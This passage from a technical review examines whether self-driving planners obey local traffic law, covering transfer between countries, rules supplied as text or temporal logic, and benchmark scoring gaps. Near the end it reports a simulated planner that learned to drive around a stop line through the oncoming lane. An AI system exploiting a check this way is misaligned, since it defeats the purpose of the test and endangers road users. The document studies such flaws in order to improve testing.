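Lower displacement did not mean better driving either. In closed-loop tests, the add-on trained without Singapore data lowered the Singapore score from 0.858 to 0.598, and the on-road share fell from 97% to 76%. The new planners also scored below the original in the other three cities. Li and colleagues point out that a planner can get a low displacement by hardly moving, and one method they tested on the Japanese maps produced eight-second paths only 12 metres long.

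### Wayve's move from Britain to the United States

Wayve's US test is the best-known example of the third design. The company trained its camera-based model mainly on British roads, then tested it in the United States before adding any American data to its training. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model performed poorly at first, improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and showed a "40X improvement" after another 400 hours. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, which reproduces the company's press release, adds that Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks.

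The gain is clearly large, but neither account defines the performance measure. It is probably not a success rate, since a percentage can rise fortyfold only if it starts at 2.5% or lower. The distance driven between safety-driver interventions would fit better, but this is a guess. The accounts also omit the absolute figures and the length of the test drives. It is unclear whether the factor of 40 includes the earlier factor of five. EV Magazine describes the final performance as comparable to the UK, but the press release describes it only as "approaching UK-equivalent performance".

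If the measure does count interventions, it doesn't measure legal compliance well. A safety driver takes over when the car seems dangerous or stuck. A car that rolls into a turn on red without stopping breaks the law, but the safety driver might let it continue if the street is empty.

Wayve did test some American rules separately, away from public roads. According to EV Magazine, pass rates rose significantly as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours, for behaviours that included turning right on red, four-way stops and merging from short motorway ramps. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn a new country's rules from a modest amount of local driving, because Britain has no turn on red for it to copy.

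Neither account gives the pass rates or the criterion for a pass. Without knowing whether a pass required a legal turn or only one without a collision, readers can't judge how well the model learned the turn.

The German results are harder to connect with rules. Wayve reports that its model, by then trained on British and American driving, performed three times better on its first drives in Germany than the British model had on its first drives in the US. The later model had already learned to drive on the right in America, while the British model had to switch sides of the road. The threefold advantage is also smaller than the fivefold gain from 100 hours of American recordings, if both were measured the same way. And the model could hardly have learned Germany's priority to the right from British or American driving, because neither country has the German rule.

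Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes later tests of one model in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia, without further training for any region. Wayve's own fleets had collected training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and partners supplied more. Thirteen of the cities (about 14%) were absent from the training data. A new city in a familiar country mostly tests how the model handles new streets. The post includes no count of traffic violations.

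Some of Wayve's later announcements use "zero-shot" more loosely. A 2026 release on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website describes zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities, but defines it as driving without city-specific fine-tuning. The training data came from over 70 countries, so the model may have learned many of the local rules from recordings. These drives are therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves under a law it has never encountered.

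Wayve does not regard training as sufficient, and told Reuters in July 2026 that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, called it the most advanced but said it is difficult to see how it makes decisions. Even a customer may therefore be unable to find out whether the model waits at a red light because it has learned the law or because cars usually waited on similar-looking streets in its training data.

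### Does learning a new country damage the old one?

Training on new recordings can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Li and colleagues measured this forgetting when they retrained their planner on 20 scenes from the suburban district in Aichi. They rewarded the planner for progress, following the route, comfort and safety. Like NOMAD, this method needs no recordings of local drivers. The new scenes contained no other vehicles, so the planner could not have learned anything about giving way from them.

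The table compares several ways to limit forgetting. The last column adds up the increase in sideways displacement at the four original sites.

| Training | Displacement on the new maps | Increase at the old sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, using the nearest expert | 12.4 m | 0 |
| New scenes only, with a penalty for moving away from the old weights | 4.0 m | 37.8 m |
| New scenes only, protecting the weights that mattered most at the old sites | 8.2 m | 4.7 m |
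| New scenes mixed with 200 old ones | 6.9 m | 0.9 m |

When training included neither old scenes nor special protection for important weights, the planner became worse at the old sites, by over 9 metres per site in the second row. Mixing in old scenes almost eliminated this damage but reduced the improvement on the new maps. Training took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, so including the old scenes adds little work if the company still has them.

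The improvement needs some caution. In a related comparison, the planner trained on mixed scenes planned to travel 187 metres in eight seconds, up from 164 metres. That is an average of 84 km/h on maps of a research campus, a suburb and a park, where such a speed is almost certainly illegal. A reader could not tell this from the displacement figure.

Old scenes protect driving skills, but they cannot by themselves preserve two contradictory rules. Suppose a company first trains a planner where turning on red is forbidden and then adds recordings from a place that permits it, with ten old scenes for every new one. With the invented rates used earlier, and no label or visible cue, the planner learns to go with a probability of

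(10/11) × 0.02 + (1/11) × 0.90 = 0.10

in both places. It has kept most of the old rule and learned hardly any of the new one. The planner can hold both rules only if something in its input separates them. Li and colleagues' planner has such a separation, because old scenes use their own experts during training and new scenes use only the shared add-on.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit this argument. They added recordings from Guangzhou in China to those from their 11 original cities and continued training on the mixture. The average error in the original cities rose from 1.24 to 1.33 metres for an older planner that doesn't use location, but fell from 1.05 to 1.04 metres for AnyD. The mixture still included the old recordings, so the older planner probably got worse more because of conflict between cities than because of forgetting. However, AnyD also has a different architecture, and an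 average over 11 cities could hide worse handling of a particular rule.

Wayve reports only benefits from mixing training data from different countries. According to the press release, training on British, American and German data improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. EV Magazine also reports lower training losses across all regions for the British and American mixture. Most driving skills, such as following a lane or braking for a pedestrian, are the same in every country, so more varied data should improve them.

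Average loss can fall even when a model gets worse at handling a local rule. Suppose 1% of recorded moments depend on a rule that differs between two countries, and mixing their data doubles the loss in those moments but reduces it by 5% in the rest. If the loss was the same in both groups before mixing, the average still falls by about 4%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that mixing had helped everywhere.

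The later results from Japan show the same pattern. EVMagz reports that Wayve built a model with only 2% Japanese data, and that performance improved in all four countries with published figures, most in Japan (up to 275%) and least in Britain (up to 150%). This makes severe forgetting unlikely, although other improvements to the model may explain part of the gains. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that an earlier doubling of performance in Japan was measured on the company's internal metric, so the measure remains undefined.

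A camera-based model may still learn Japanese rules when only 2% of its training data comes from Japan. Data from other countries outweighs Japanese data by 49 to 1, but Japanese writing on a sign is easily more than 49 times as common in Japan as elsewhere, so a picture that contains it was probably taken in Japan. Mixing data from different places is more dangerous for New York City, where the pictures may contain no such cue. For a place like that, a company should add both local recordings and a label for the jurisdiction.

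The company should also repeat its old tests after adding a country, with a separate result for each rule. After Wayve's move to America, for example, a model that has learned to turn right on red in California could start making the equivalent left turn on red in London, where it is illegal. Wayve could check for this by counting the model's left turns at British red lights before and after the American training.

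## Can local rules be supplied as text or as formal logic?

In principle, a company can use one driving model in several jurisdictions and give it the local rules, either as legal text that a language model reads or as logical formulas that a program checks. When the law changes, the company can replace a paragraph or a formula without changing the driving model. There is still little evidence for this approach. No planner that looks up traffic law as it drives seems to have a published closed-loop result, and the most carefully tested formulas cover only parts of German law.

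*MILD* (2026), a design for a system that mediates between a driver and a car, keeps traffic rules in a separate store with version numbers. It labels each passage with its jurisdiction and clause, so engineers can later see which rules the system consulted. The paper argues that rules held only in a model's parameters are brittle and expensive to maintain. Ma and colleagues prefer to train the rules into the model, because a system that looks them up can retrieve the wrong one.

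### From the driving handbook to a new plan

In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li and colleagues present LLaDA, an early method that supplies local rules as text. Its inputs, all text, are the current plan, the local driving handbook, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected. The language model GPT-4 first picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation. A text search then finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. Finally, GPT-4 reads those paragraphs and revises the plan.

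In the paper's main example, a car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, and cross traffic honks at it. LLaDA finds the rule against this turn in the local traffic handbook and changes the plan so that the car waits. LLaDA needs no training, so moving to another city only requires a different handbook.

The keyword search can miss a rule that the handbook words differently. It can also miss rules that apply because something is absent. At an unmarked German junction, for example, nothing unusual happens that would suggest the keyword "priority". Li and colleagues also acknowledge that LLaDA can't yet detect by itself that a situation is unexpected, so a human driver has to notice and ask.

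### What the Singapore-to-Boston test measured

Li and colleagues tested LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a version of the language model GPT-3.5 trained to write out paths. They trained GPT-Driver on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it on the Boston part. GPT-Driver planned a path, LLaDA wrote guidelines based on the local rules, and GPT-Driver planned again. The average distance from the recorded path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%.

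The paper gives no error ranges for these changes. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled moments across both cities, so 0.02 percentage points is roughly one planned path. The one-centimetre gain could mean that LLaDA improved the path by three metres in one scene out of 300, perhaps by correcting an illegal manoeuvre, or that every path improved by a centimetre, which would have nothing to do with the law.

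The test also left little room for improvement. In a study described earlier, a planner trained on Boston recordings had an average error of 0.61 metres in Boston, although the planner was different and the researchers may have averaged the errors differently. Each test path lasts three seconds and starts from the recorded car's position, already on the correct side of the road. The test was also open-loop.

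The comparison doesn't show that the local rules caused the gain, because planning a second time with any sensible advice might have helped. Giving LLaDA the Singapore handbook in Boston would have tested this. A better measure would be the number of illegal manoeuvres before and after replanning, in scenes where the two cities' laws differ.

One of the paper's figure captions wrongly says that traffic drives on the right in Singapore and on the left in California. LLaDA's advice in the same figure, to keep left in Singapore, is correct. The mistake probably didn't affect the results, but it shows why someone should check rules written as text before a car relies on them.

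Li and colleagues also showed 24 people eight of LLaDA's instructions and the relevant local law. About 83% found the instructions very or extremely helpful, but only about 70% thought the instructions strictly followed the law. Li and colleagues don't explain which instructions the others objected to.

### Retrieving the law for each scene

Later systems search by meaning instead of by keyword. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4o to describe the view from a car's cameras and write a search query. Their program compares the query with Boston's traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driving manual and selected court cases. It picks the closest paragraphs, then the five closest sentences. GPT-4o then separates binding rules from safety advice and judges whether each possible action is legal and safe.

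On 30 situations described in text, the system chose the right action every time, compared with 76% of the time without the retrieved rules. However, these situations came from the same rules and manual that the system searches. On 35 nuScenes samples chosen because traffic rules mattered in them, the system was right in 32.

The researchers then replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and the system correctly judged a right turn on red to be illegal. This is one example, and it compares two different manoeuvres, because a right turn in Singapore crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in Boston. A fairer test would use left turns on red in Singapore, with and without a sign that permits them.

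One of the text situations also shows how a system can treat advice as law. A car on the through road approaches a T-junction without signs, and the manual advises even drivers with the right of way to make sure that others are yielding. The system judged it illegal to continue at constant speed, and the researchers counted this as correct. A planner that treats all such advice as binding would often stop where it has priority.

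In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why retrieval goes wrong. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road features and events it applies to, such as a T-junction or a work zone. A language model then predicted these labels. With standard retrieval, it found 92.5% of the correct labels, but only 39.7% of the labels it chose were correct. Without retrieval, only 19.3% were correct, and the model often labelled provisions that only mention traffic lights as applying to crosswalks.

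Their own method trains a short string of numbers for each label, which the language model reads along with the provision. It found 95.3% of the correct labels, and 76.3% of the labels it chose were correct. A program then selects a provision only if the scene has every feature in the provision's labels, so one wrong extra label can exclude a law that applies. For example, if a red-light rule is wrongly labeled "crosswalk", the program won't select it at a junction without a crosswalk.

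Jian and colleagues also turned the selected provisions into short lists of what a car must and must not do. Compared with hand-written lists, theirs scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are about twice those of lists produced with standard retrieval. The score is a crude measure of legal accuracy because it counts shared words, and one missing word can reverse a rule.

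They attached such lists to over 1,500 kilometres of road on digital maps of nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China, so the slow reading is done before the car sets off. They also built an onboard monitor and tested it on 20 automated vehicles in China, where it recorded 85% of them crossing lane markings illegally. The monitor reports violations but doesn't change how the vehicle drives.

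### Speed, and whether planners do what the text tells them

Li and colleagues considered LLaDA too slow for closed-loop driving. Cai and colleagues' system takes 2 seconds to respond with a full explanation and 0.67 seconds with a short answer. These figures apparently exclude the time needed to describe the camera images. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. When Cai and colleagues ran the system in a car on a university campus, a human drove.

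Language-based planners can now be much faster. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents LAD, a planner built on a small language model. LAD produces a path in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 milliseconds if it first writes up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. In closed-loop nuPlan tests on difficult scenes, it scored 70.8, compared with 68.9 for a version without the language model and its training text.

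LAD does not retrieve traffic law, and ten tokens can explain little of a legal rule. LAD takes 222 milliseconds with 40 tokens, so a 100-word explanation would take well over half a second. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes the language model's delay as considerable and avoids it by running the model separately from the faster planner.

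Delay is probably a minor problem for most local rules, because rules such as a city's default on turning on red don't change from one second to the next. A car can look up such a rule when it enters the city, or a company can store it on the map, so only the facts of the scene need quick updates.

A planner may also fail to act on the text it receives. *Language2Drive* (2026) gave driving models written instructions in the CARLA simulator. Each of its 64 situations had two alternative instructions, each phrased in three ways, for 384 closed-loop runs per model. Under a strict criterion, SimLingo carried out the instruction in 7.8% of runs and LMDrive in 12.2%. Under a looser criterion, SimLingo did so in 48.7% and LMDrive in 29.2%.

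The paired instructions test whether the text changes the driving. SimLingo completed both alternatives in 1.0% of pairs and LMDrive in none, so it is risky to assume that a planner will wait because its input includes an instruction to wait. These were ordinary driving instructions, and a planner trained on legal instructions might do better.

### Turning on red as a formula

Logic avoids this problem if a program checks each path before the car follows it. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. It adds operators such as G, "at every moment", and O, "at this or some earlier moment", to the usual symbols for "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). A rule for turning on red could be

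G [ (C ∧ R) ⇒ (P ∧ O(S) ∧ ¬K) ]

The letters stand for facts that are true or false at each moment:

- C: the car is crossing the stop line.
- R: its light is red.
- P: the law permits this turn here.
- S: the car is standing still at this stop line.
- K: somebody with priority is in conflict with the car.

In words, the car may cross the line on red only if the turn is permitted there, the car has stopped, and nobody with priority is in its way. S has to refer to this line, because otherwise a stop at the previous junction would count.

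When the car moves to another jurisdiction, only the definition of P has to change.

| Place | Definition of P |
| --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Turning right ∧ ¬(a sign forbids it) |
| New York City | Turning right ∧ a sign permits it |
| Germany | Turning right ∧ a green-arrow plate is present |
| Singapore | Turning left ∧ a sign permits it |
| Britain | Always false |

Suppose a car stops at a red light for two seconds, sees no sign and no other traffic, and turns right. C and R are true as it crosses the line, S was true earlier, and K is false. P is true in San Francisco but false in New York City, so the drive satisfies the formula only in San Francisco. If the car doesn't stop, it violates the formula in both cities.

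The formula only forbids illegal turns. A car that never crosses on red satisfies it, even if the car waits at the line indefinitely, so something else has to make the car move.

Other rules need more than a change to one term. In Germany, a formula for unmarked junctions must include which car is on the right. In California, it must also include which car entered first.

### German traffic law in temporal logic

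In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic formulas in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined the terms, and combined them into a formula.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022). They gave each approach to a junction a priority number based on its signs. The number is usually 4 or 5 for a priority road, 3 for a road without a sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 1 for a stop sign, and 0 for a green-arrow plate. The car with the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal and no traffic lights are working, the car from the right goes first.

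The hardest part is precisely defining phrases that the law leaves vague. The table shows some of the two papers' definitions.

| Phrase | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still, to within 0.1 m/s, for three seconds within a metre of the line |
| Endangering another car at a junction | Making it brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres, or leaving too short a gap (1 second before it arrives or 0.5 seconds after it leaves) |
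| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding traffic | Driving 54 km/h or more below the speed that the rules and conditions allow |

These numbers are partly judgement calls. For example, *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) requires a stop of only one second at a stop sign, not three, so a car could satisfy one version of the rule and break the other.

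The safe distance on motorways depends just as much on such choices. In the formula, a following car at speed v₁ must keep at least this distance from a leading car at speed v₂:

v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂) + v₁t

a₁ and a₂ are the maximum deceleration of each car, and t is the follower's reaction time. The motorway paper sets them to 10 m/s², 10.5 m/s² and 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 108 km/h, the distance is 11 metres. A human reaction time of one second would increase it to 32 metres. A common German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 metres.

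### Checking the formulas on recorded traffic

A program checked over 2,500 recorded vehicles against the motorway formulas. Most of the vehicles came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The recordings last only seconds and contain no stopping or reversing, so perfect scores on the rules on stopping and reversing mean little.

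A low score can mean that people drive illegally or that the formula is too strict. The safe-distance formula is probably not too strict, because it assumes a reaction time that few people could match, which shortens the distance it requires. A planner trained to imitate these drivers would probably learn to follow too closely.

At two German junctions from the inD dataset, almost all drivers gave way as the formulas require, and about 90% obeyed the stop-line rule. Most of the rest rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line. Signs regulate both junctions, so these recordings don't test priority to the right. Maierhofer and colleagues checked that rule on scenes they built by hand. Their formulas also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and trams, and assume a clear view of the junction.

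A duty can easily be lost when a rule is split across formulas, as with the green-arrow plate. The German red-light formula exempts cars that turn right at the plate, and the priority formula requires them to give way. None of the five formulas printed in the paper requires them to stop first, although its table of signs mentions this duty. The further rules on the project's website may cover it. The turn-on-red rule above avoids this gap by putting permission, stopping and giving way in a single formula.

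*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts exceptions in the "if" part of a rule, as in the German red-light formula. This keeps each formula short, but whoever adds an exception must check that another rule covers the duties that come with that exception.

### When two rules conflict

A planner that adds up penalties may eventually break the law. Suppose an illegal turn adds a penalty of 5 points and each second of waiting adds 0.1. After more than 50 seconds at a red light, turning illegally has a lower penalty than waiting.

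Rule hierarchies prevent this by ranking the rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two paths by the most important rule that each one breaks. The path for which that rule ranks lower is better, however many minor rules it breaks. If the two rules rank equally, the path that breaks its rule less severely is better. In the planner with the one-second stop, the stop-sign rule ranks above a minimum-speed rule, so the car slows down and stops.

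Ranking the law above progress also makes the car wait at a red light where turning on red is illegal, however long the wait. But the same ranking can leave a car stuck. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a double line. If avoiding collisions ranks first, obeying the line second and making progress last, the car will wait until somebody moves the lorry rather than cross the line.

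RAD, a hand-written planner by Ghosh and colleagues, deals with this by reducing its penalties for driving in the wrong direction or outside the permitted area when it detects a blockage. *ScenicRules* (2026) also changes the ranking of rules to fit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above keeping to its side of the road. When such exceptions apply depends on local law, so the ranking may need to change between jurisdictions along with the rules.

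*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes adapting the lower-ranked rules to the local driving culture while keeping the safety rules on top. It argues that this never compromises safety. That is true only if the system correctly measures whether the car is following the safety rules, because a top-ranked collision rule can't protect a cyclist the car hasn't detected.

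### Choosing between text and logic

Text is easier to obtain than formal logic and covers more of the law, but a model can leave out the conditions that make a rule correct. In one example, LLaDA advises a car on a German motorway to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind. In slow traffic, German law requires cars in the left lane to move left and all others to move right, leaving a corridor between them. The motorway formula contains this distinction, but a car in the left lane that followed LLaDA's advice could block the corridor.

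Someone has to write the formulas if traffic rules are supplied as formal logic. Jian and colleagues describe this work as labour-intensive and costly to keep up to date. Language models can draft the formulas, but the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a system that does this, translated only 72.9% of rules correctly with GPT-4. Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes.

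Translating a rule into formal logic can also leave its vague terms undefined. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses a single symbol, SG, for the "safe gap" that British drivers are instructed to wait for, so someone still has to decide how many seconds a safe gap is.

A formula also depends on correct information about the scene. If a car judges each of the five terms in the turn-on-red rule correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it misjudges at least one in about 10% of cases. Rules supplied as text have the same weakness, since Li and colleagues found LLaDA sensitive to the quality of its scene descriptions.

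For rules that a car needs every day, it is probably better to combine text and formal logic. A language model can draft the local rules in advance, lawyers can correct them, and a program can apply the result on the road. This gives people a chance to find mistakes before they affect any car's driving. A model that reads the law during the drive may make a new mistake in every scene, though it could help with unusual situations that no formula covers.

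*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses logic during training instead. A program checks the model's possible actions against British rules on speed, following distance and giving way. It gives each action one point for every applicable rule it obeys and minus one for every rule it breaks, then averages the points. Training also penalizes the model for departing from an expert's driving.

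The share of checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% on CARLA recordings it hadn't trained on. The test was offline, and the same kind of checker supplied both the reward and the final score. The checker relies on a vision-language model to describe the scene, so if that model misses a pedestrian, neither the training nor the test penalises a failure to yield. This approach also loses the main advantage of separate rules, because moving the driving model to Germany would require new formulas and another round of training.

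### Foreign forecasts and missing legal options

Supplying the correct local rules doesn't fix a predictor that forecasts driving based on another country's habits. The German formula for endangering another car depends on whether that car will reach the shared area within the next second. A program can check this directly in a recording, but in a moving car it has to rely on a forecast. If the predictor forecasts that the car from the right will stop, as in the earlier example of the German junction, the formula detects no danger and allows the planner to proceed.

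The precaution suggested for that junction also works here if the program assumes that a car with priority will keep coming until it has visibly stopped.

A filter can only choose among the paths the planner offers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that retrieves the relevant rules and removes manoeuvres that would break them. This works if at least one legal manoeuvre remains.

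Suppose a planner cloned in San Francisco proposes six paths at a red light in New York City, each with a 90% chance of turning, as in the earlier example. If the paths were independent, all six would be illegal 53% of the time. They would probably resemble one another, which would make this more likely. When the rule is which side of the road to drive on, more proposals may not help at all, since a planner that has only learned to keep right may never propose a path that keeps left.

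Adding hand-written paths gives the filter legal options to choose from. A path that brakes to a stop at the line provides one at most red lights, and a path that follows the lane's direction on the map provides one on the correct side of the road. Ghosh and colleagues' combined planner already scores learned and hand-written paths together. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that instead repairs illegal paths. The program first checks whether a legal repair exists, and it ran in real time in simulators and on a real vehicle.

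Both remedies have to act while the car still has room to stop. At 30 km/h, a car needs 5.8 metres to stop under hard braking. If the filter rejects a turn when the car is 5 metres from the line, the car cannot stop in time and has no legal path left. If a system takes 0.67 seconds to process the law, the car travels another 5.6 metres before it can respond.

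## How can one test whether a model obeys the local rules?

Common benchmark scores measure whether a planner drives safely or like a human, but most are poor measures of whether it obeys local law. A planner can drive on the wrong side of the road and still get a high open-loop score, or turn illegally on red and lose no points in a closed-loop test. A better test is to run the planner in the same scene under two different laws and count its mistakes under each. A few dozen trials without a mistake are still only weak evidence that it obeys the law, and even a long driving record doesn't test rules that never came up.

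### What path error rewards

nuPlan's open-loop score shows how loosely path error relates to the law. The benchmark's documentation, nuPlan (2023), describes comparing the planned path with the recorded one over the next 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula for turning an error in metres into a mark:

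max(0, 1 − error / 8)

The average error and the error at the end each get such a mark. Two similar marks cover the car's heading and count double.

Suppose the planned path runs parallel to the recorded one but 3.5 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. Both distance marks are 0.56 and both heading marks are 1, so the score is

(0.56 + 0.56 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 0.85

The planner still gets 85% of the marks when it drives on the wrong side throughout the scene. A legal path can score much lower. If the recorded driver turns on red and gets 30 metres away within eight seconds, a planner that waits at the line misses the recorded position by far more than the 16 metres the benchmark allows at that point. If more than 30% of the paths in a scene miss by too much, the scene scores zero.

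Path error is also a poor measure of driving in general. Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop scores of 83 planners. This makes LLaDA's one-centimetre gain in Boston hard to interpret.

### What closed-loop scores leave out

nuPlan's closed-loop score is a weighted average of four marks: time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Four multipliers can reduce it to zero. They cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and making too little progress. No part of the score covers red lights, giving way or reserved lanes.

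This omission can make illegal driving score higher than legal driving, because the benchmark measures progress against the recorded driver. If that driver waited at a red light for the whole scene, a planner that turns illegally gets a full score as long as it turns smoothly and no other road user comes close. If the recorded driver turned on red, a planner that waits makes less than 20% of the driver's progress and scores zero, even though waiting was legal.

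The score penalises driving on the wrong side of the road only above a certain speed. Moving up to 2 metres against the traffic within one second carries no penalty, moving between 2 and 6 metres halves the score, and moving more than 6 metres reduces it to zero. A car can therefore drive on the wrong side at 7 km/h without penalty, and at 20 km/h it still keeps half its score.

The nuPlan benchmark penalizes failing to give way only if it leads to a crash or a near miss, defined as less than 0.95 seconds to a collision. It treats a side collision between moving cars as the planner's fault only if the planner's car was not fully inside one lane or one path through the junction. A car that ignores priority to the right and gets hit in the side could therefore avoid a penalty. Dauner and colleagues describe side collisions in junctions as the planner's fault, so under their description the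 car would be penalized.

Speed limits are the only rule where the score balances obeying the law against matching human drivers. Dauner and colleagues point out that the recorded drivers often speed, so a planner that obeys the limit can hardly get full marks for progress. Obeying the limit still gives a higher score than speeding. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and the recorded driver does 33. A planner that keeps to the limit covers 91% of the driver's distance and loses about 0.03 points out of 1, while a planner that matches the driver loses 0.15 for speeding.

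The table compares this score with NAVSIM v2 and the realism score from Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge.

| Rule | nuPlan, closed loop | NAVSIM v2 | Waymo's realism score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side of the road | Yes, except at very low speed | Yes, outside junctions and except at very low speed | No |
| Red lights | No | Yes, unless the recorded driver also crossed | Only likeness to recorded drivers |
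| Giving way | Only crashes and near misses | Only crashes and near misses | Only likeness in crashes and near misses |
| Bus and tram lanes | No | No | No |
| Speed limit | Yes | No | Only likeness in speed |

The NAVSIM exception for violations by the recorded driver is still in use. *CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a new planner, describes the exception as part of the corrected scoring program. The red-light check also covers only the lights in the program's data, so a planner cannot fail it for running a light that is missing from the data.

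### Legal driving and typical driving

Waymo added red lights to its realism score in 2025, but a simulator can lose marks for obeying them. According to Waymo, each entry produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, and the score depends on how probable they make what really happened. Suppose a share r of real drivers break some rule, and simulated drivers break it with probability q. The average log-likelihood is

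r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals r. If 30% of real drivers break the rule, simulated drivers who do the same score −0.61. Simulated drivers who break it only 2% of the time score −1.19, so the more law-abiding simulation loses. The effect on the published score is smaller because red lights are one of ten quantities in it.

Waymo's description also defines a violation as a vehicle passing a red light, with no stated exception for legal turns. In a city that allows turns on red, some of the "violations" that a simulator has to reproduce are probably legal.

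A score like this is suitable for evaluating a predictor, but it is poor evidence that a planner drives legally. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse treats the challenge as a case study in reducing human-like driving to a single number.

Wu and colleagues argue for using the realism score together with nuPlan's, because a planner can get a high nuPlan score by driving more cautiously than people do. That is a good reason to report both, but neither score measures whether the planner follows the rules on right of way or bus lanes, so testing legal compliance requires a separate result for each rule.

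### A test that changes only the law

A tester can isolate a local rule by building pairs of scenes with the same road, traffic and signals but in different jurisdictions. Ma and colleagues swapped rules in this way to filter the questions for GeoDrive-Bench, and the same idea would work for driving. To test turning on red, both scenes could show an otherwise empty four-way junction with a red light, no sign about turning, and a car in the right-hand lane whose route turns right. One scene would be set in San Francisco and the other in New York City.

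The planner's input has to differ between the copies, or the planner has no basis for acting differently. The tester can change the region label if the planner takes one, or the handbook if it reads one. If a camera-based planner has neither, the tester has to change the number plates, signs or street furniture, and the test then also measures whether the planner can recognise the place.

Before the test, a lawyer should write down whether the law requires, permits or forbids a given manoeuvre in each scene. For example, a car may turn right at a red light after a full stop in San Francisco, but not in New York City. Writing this down beforehand stops testers from deciding afterwards that a strange manoeuvre was reasonable.

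The definition of a violation also has to be exact. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 cases in which CARLA recorded one of the self-play planners from Tartu running a red light. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, while the planner's training penalised only touching the line on red. Most of the recorded violations therefore came from the difference between the two definitions.

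The other 16% were worse than ordinary red-light running. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, and the planner had learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. A test that checks only whether the car crosses the line would miss this. Testers should use local law to define a violation and also look at how the car got through the junction.

The test should count both how often the model turns where the law forbids it and how often it waits where the law allows the turn. The table gives invented results for four planners.

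| Planner | Turns where forbidden | Waits where allowed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never turns on red | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from unlabelled recordings of both cities | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Copied San Francisco's drivers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Applies the local rule | 1% | 12% | 13% |

A planner that ignores the jurisdiction turns with the same probability p in both places. Its error rate is p where the turn is forbidden and 1 − p where it is allowed, so the two rates always add up to 100%. A sum well below 100% shows that the planner responds to the jurisdiction. Scoring only the forbidden turns would rank the planner that never turns first, even though it has learned nothing about the rule. That planner is still the safest of the four, so the two rates should be reported separately.

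The test should include some scenes where the correct action is the same in both cities, such as waiting at a red light to go straight on. If changing the label from San Francisco to New York City changes the planner's behaviour in these scenes, the planner has linked the label to something other than the rule on turning.

### What a tester can match

In simulation, a tester can make two copies of a scene, one for each place, and match almost everything the simulator represents, including the position of every car and when the light changes. Giving way is harder to test than stopping at red lights because the other drivers also follow local law. At an unmarked T-junction, a driver coming from a side road on the right goes first in Germany and waits in California. The two copies can be identical until the planner has to decide, but after that the simulated drivers should follow the local rule.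 If the driver in the German copy waited as a Californian would, a planner that wrongly went first would cause no conflict.

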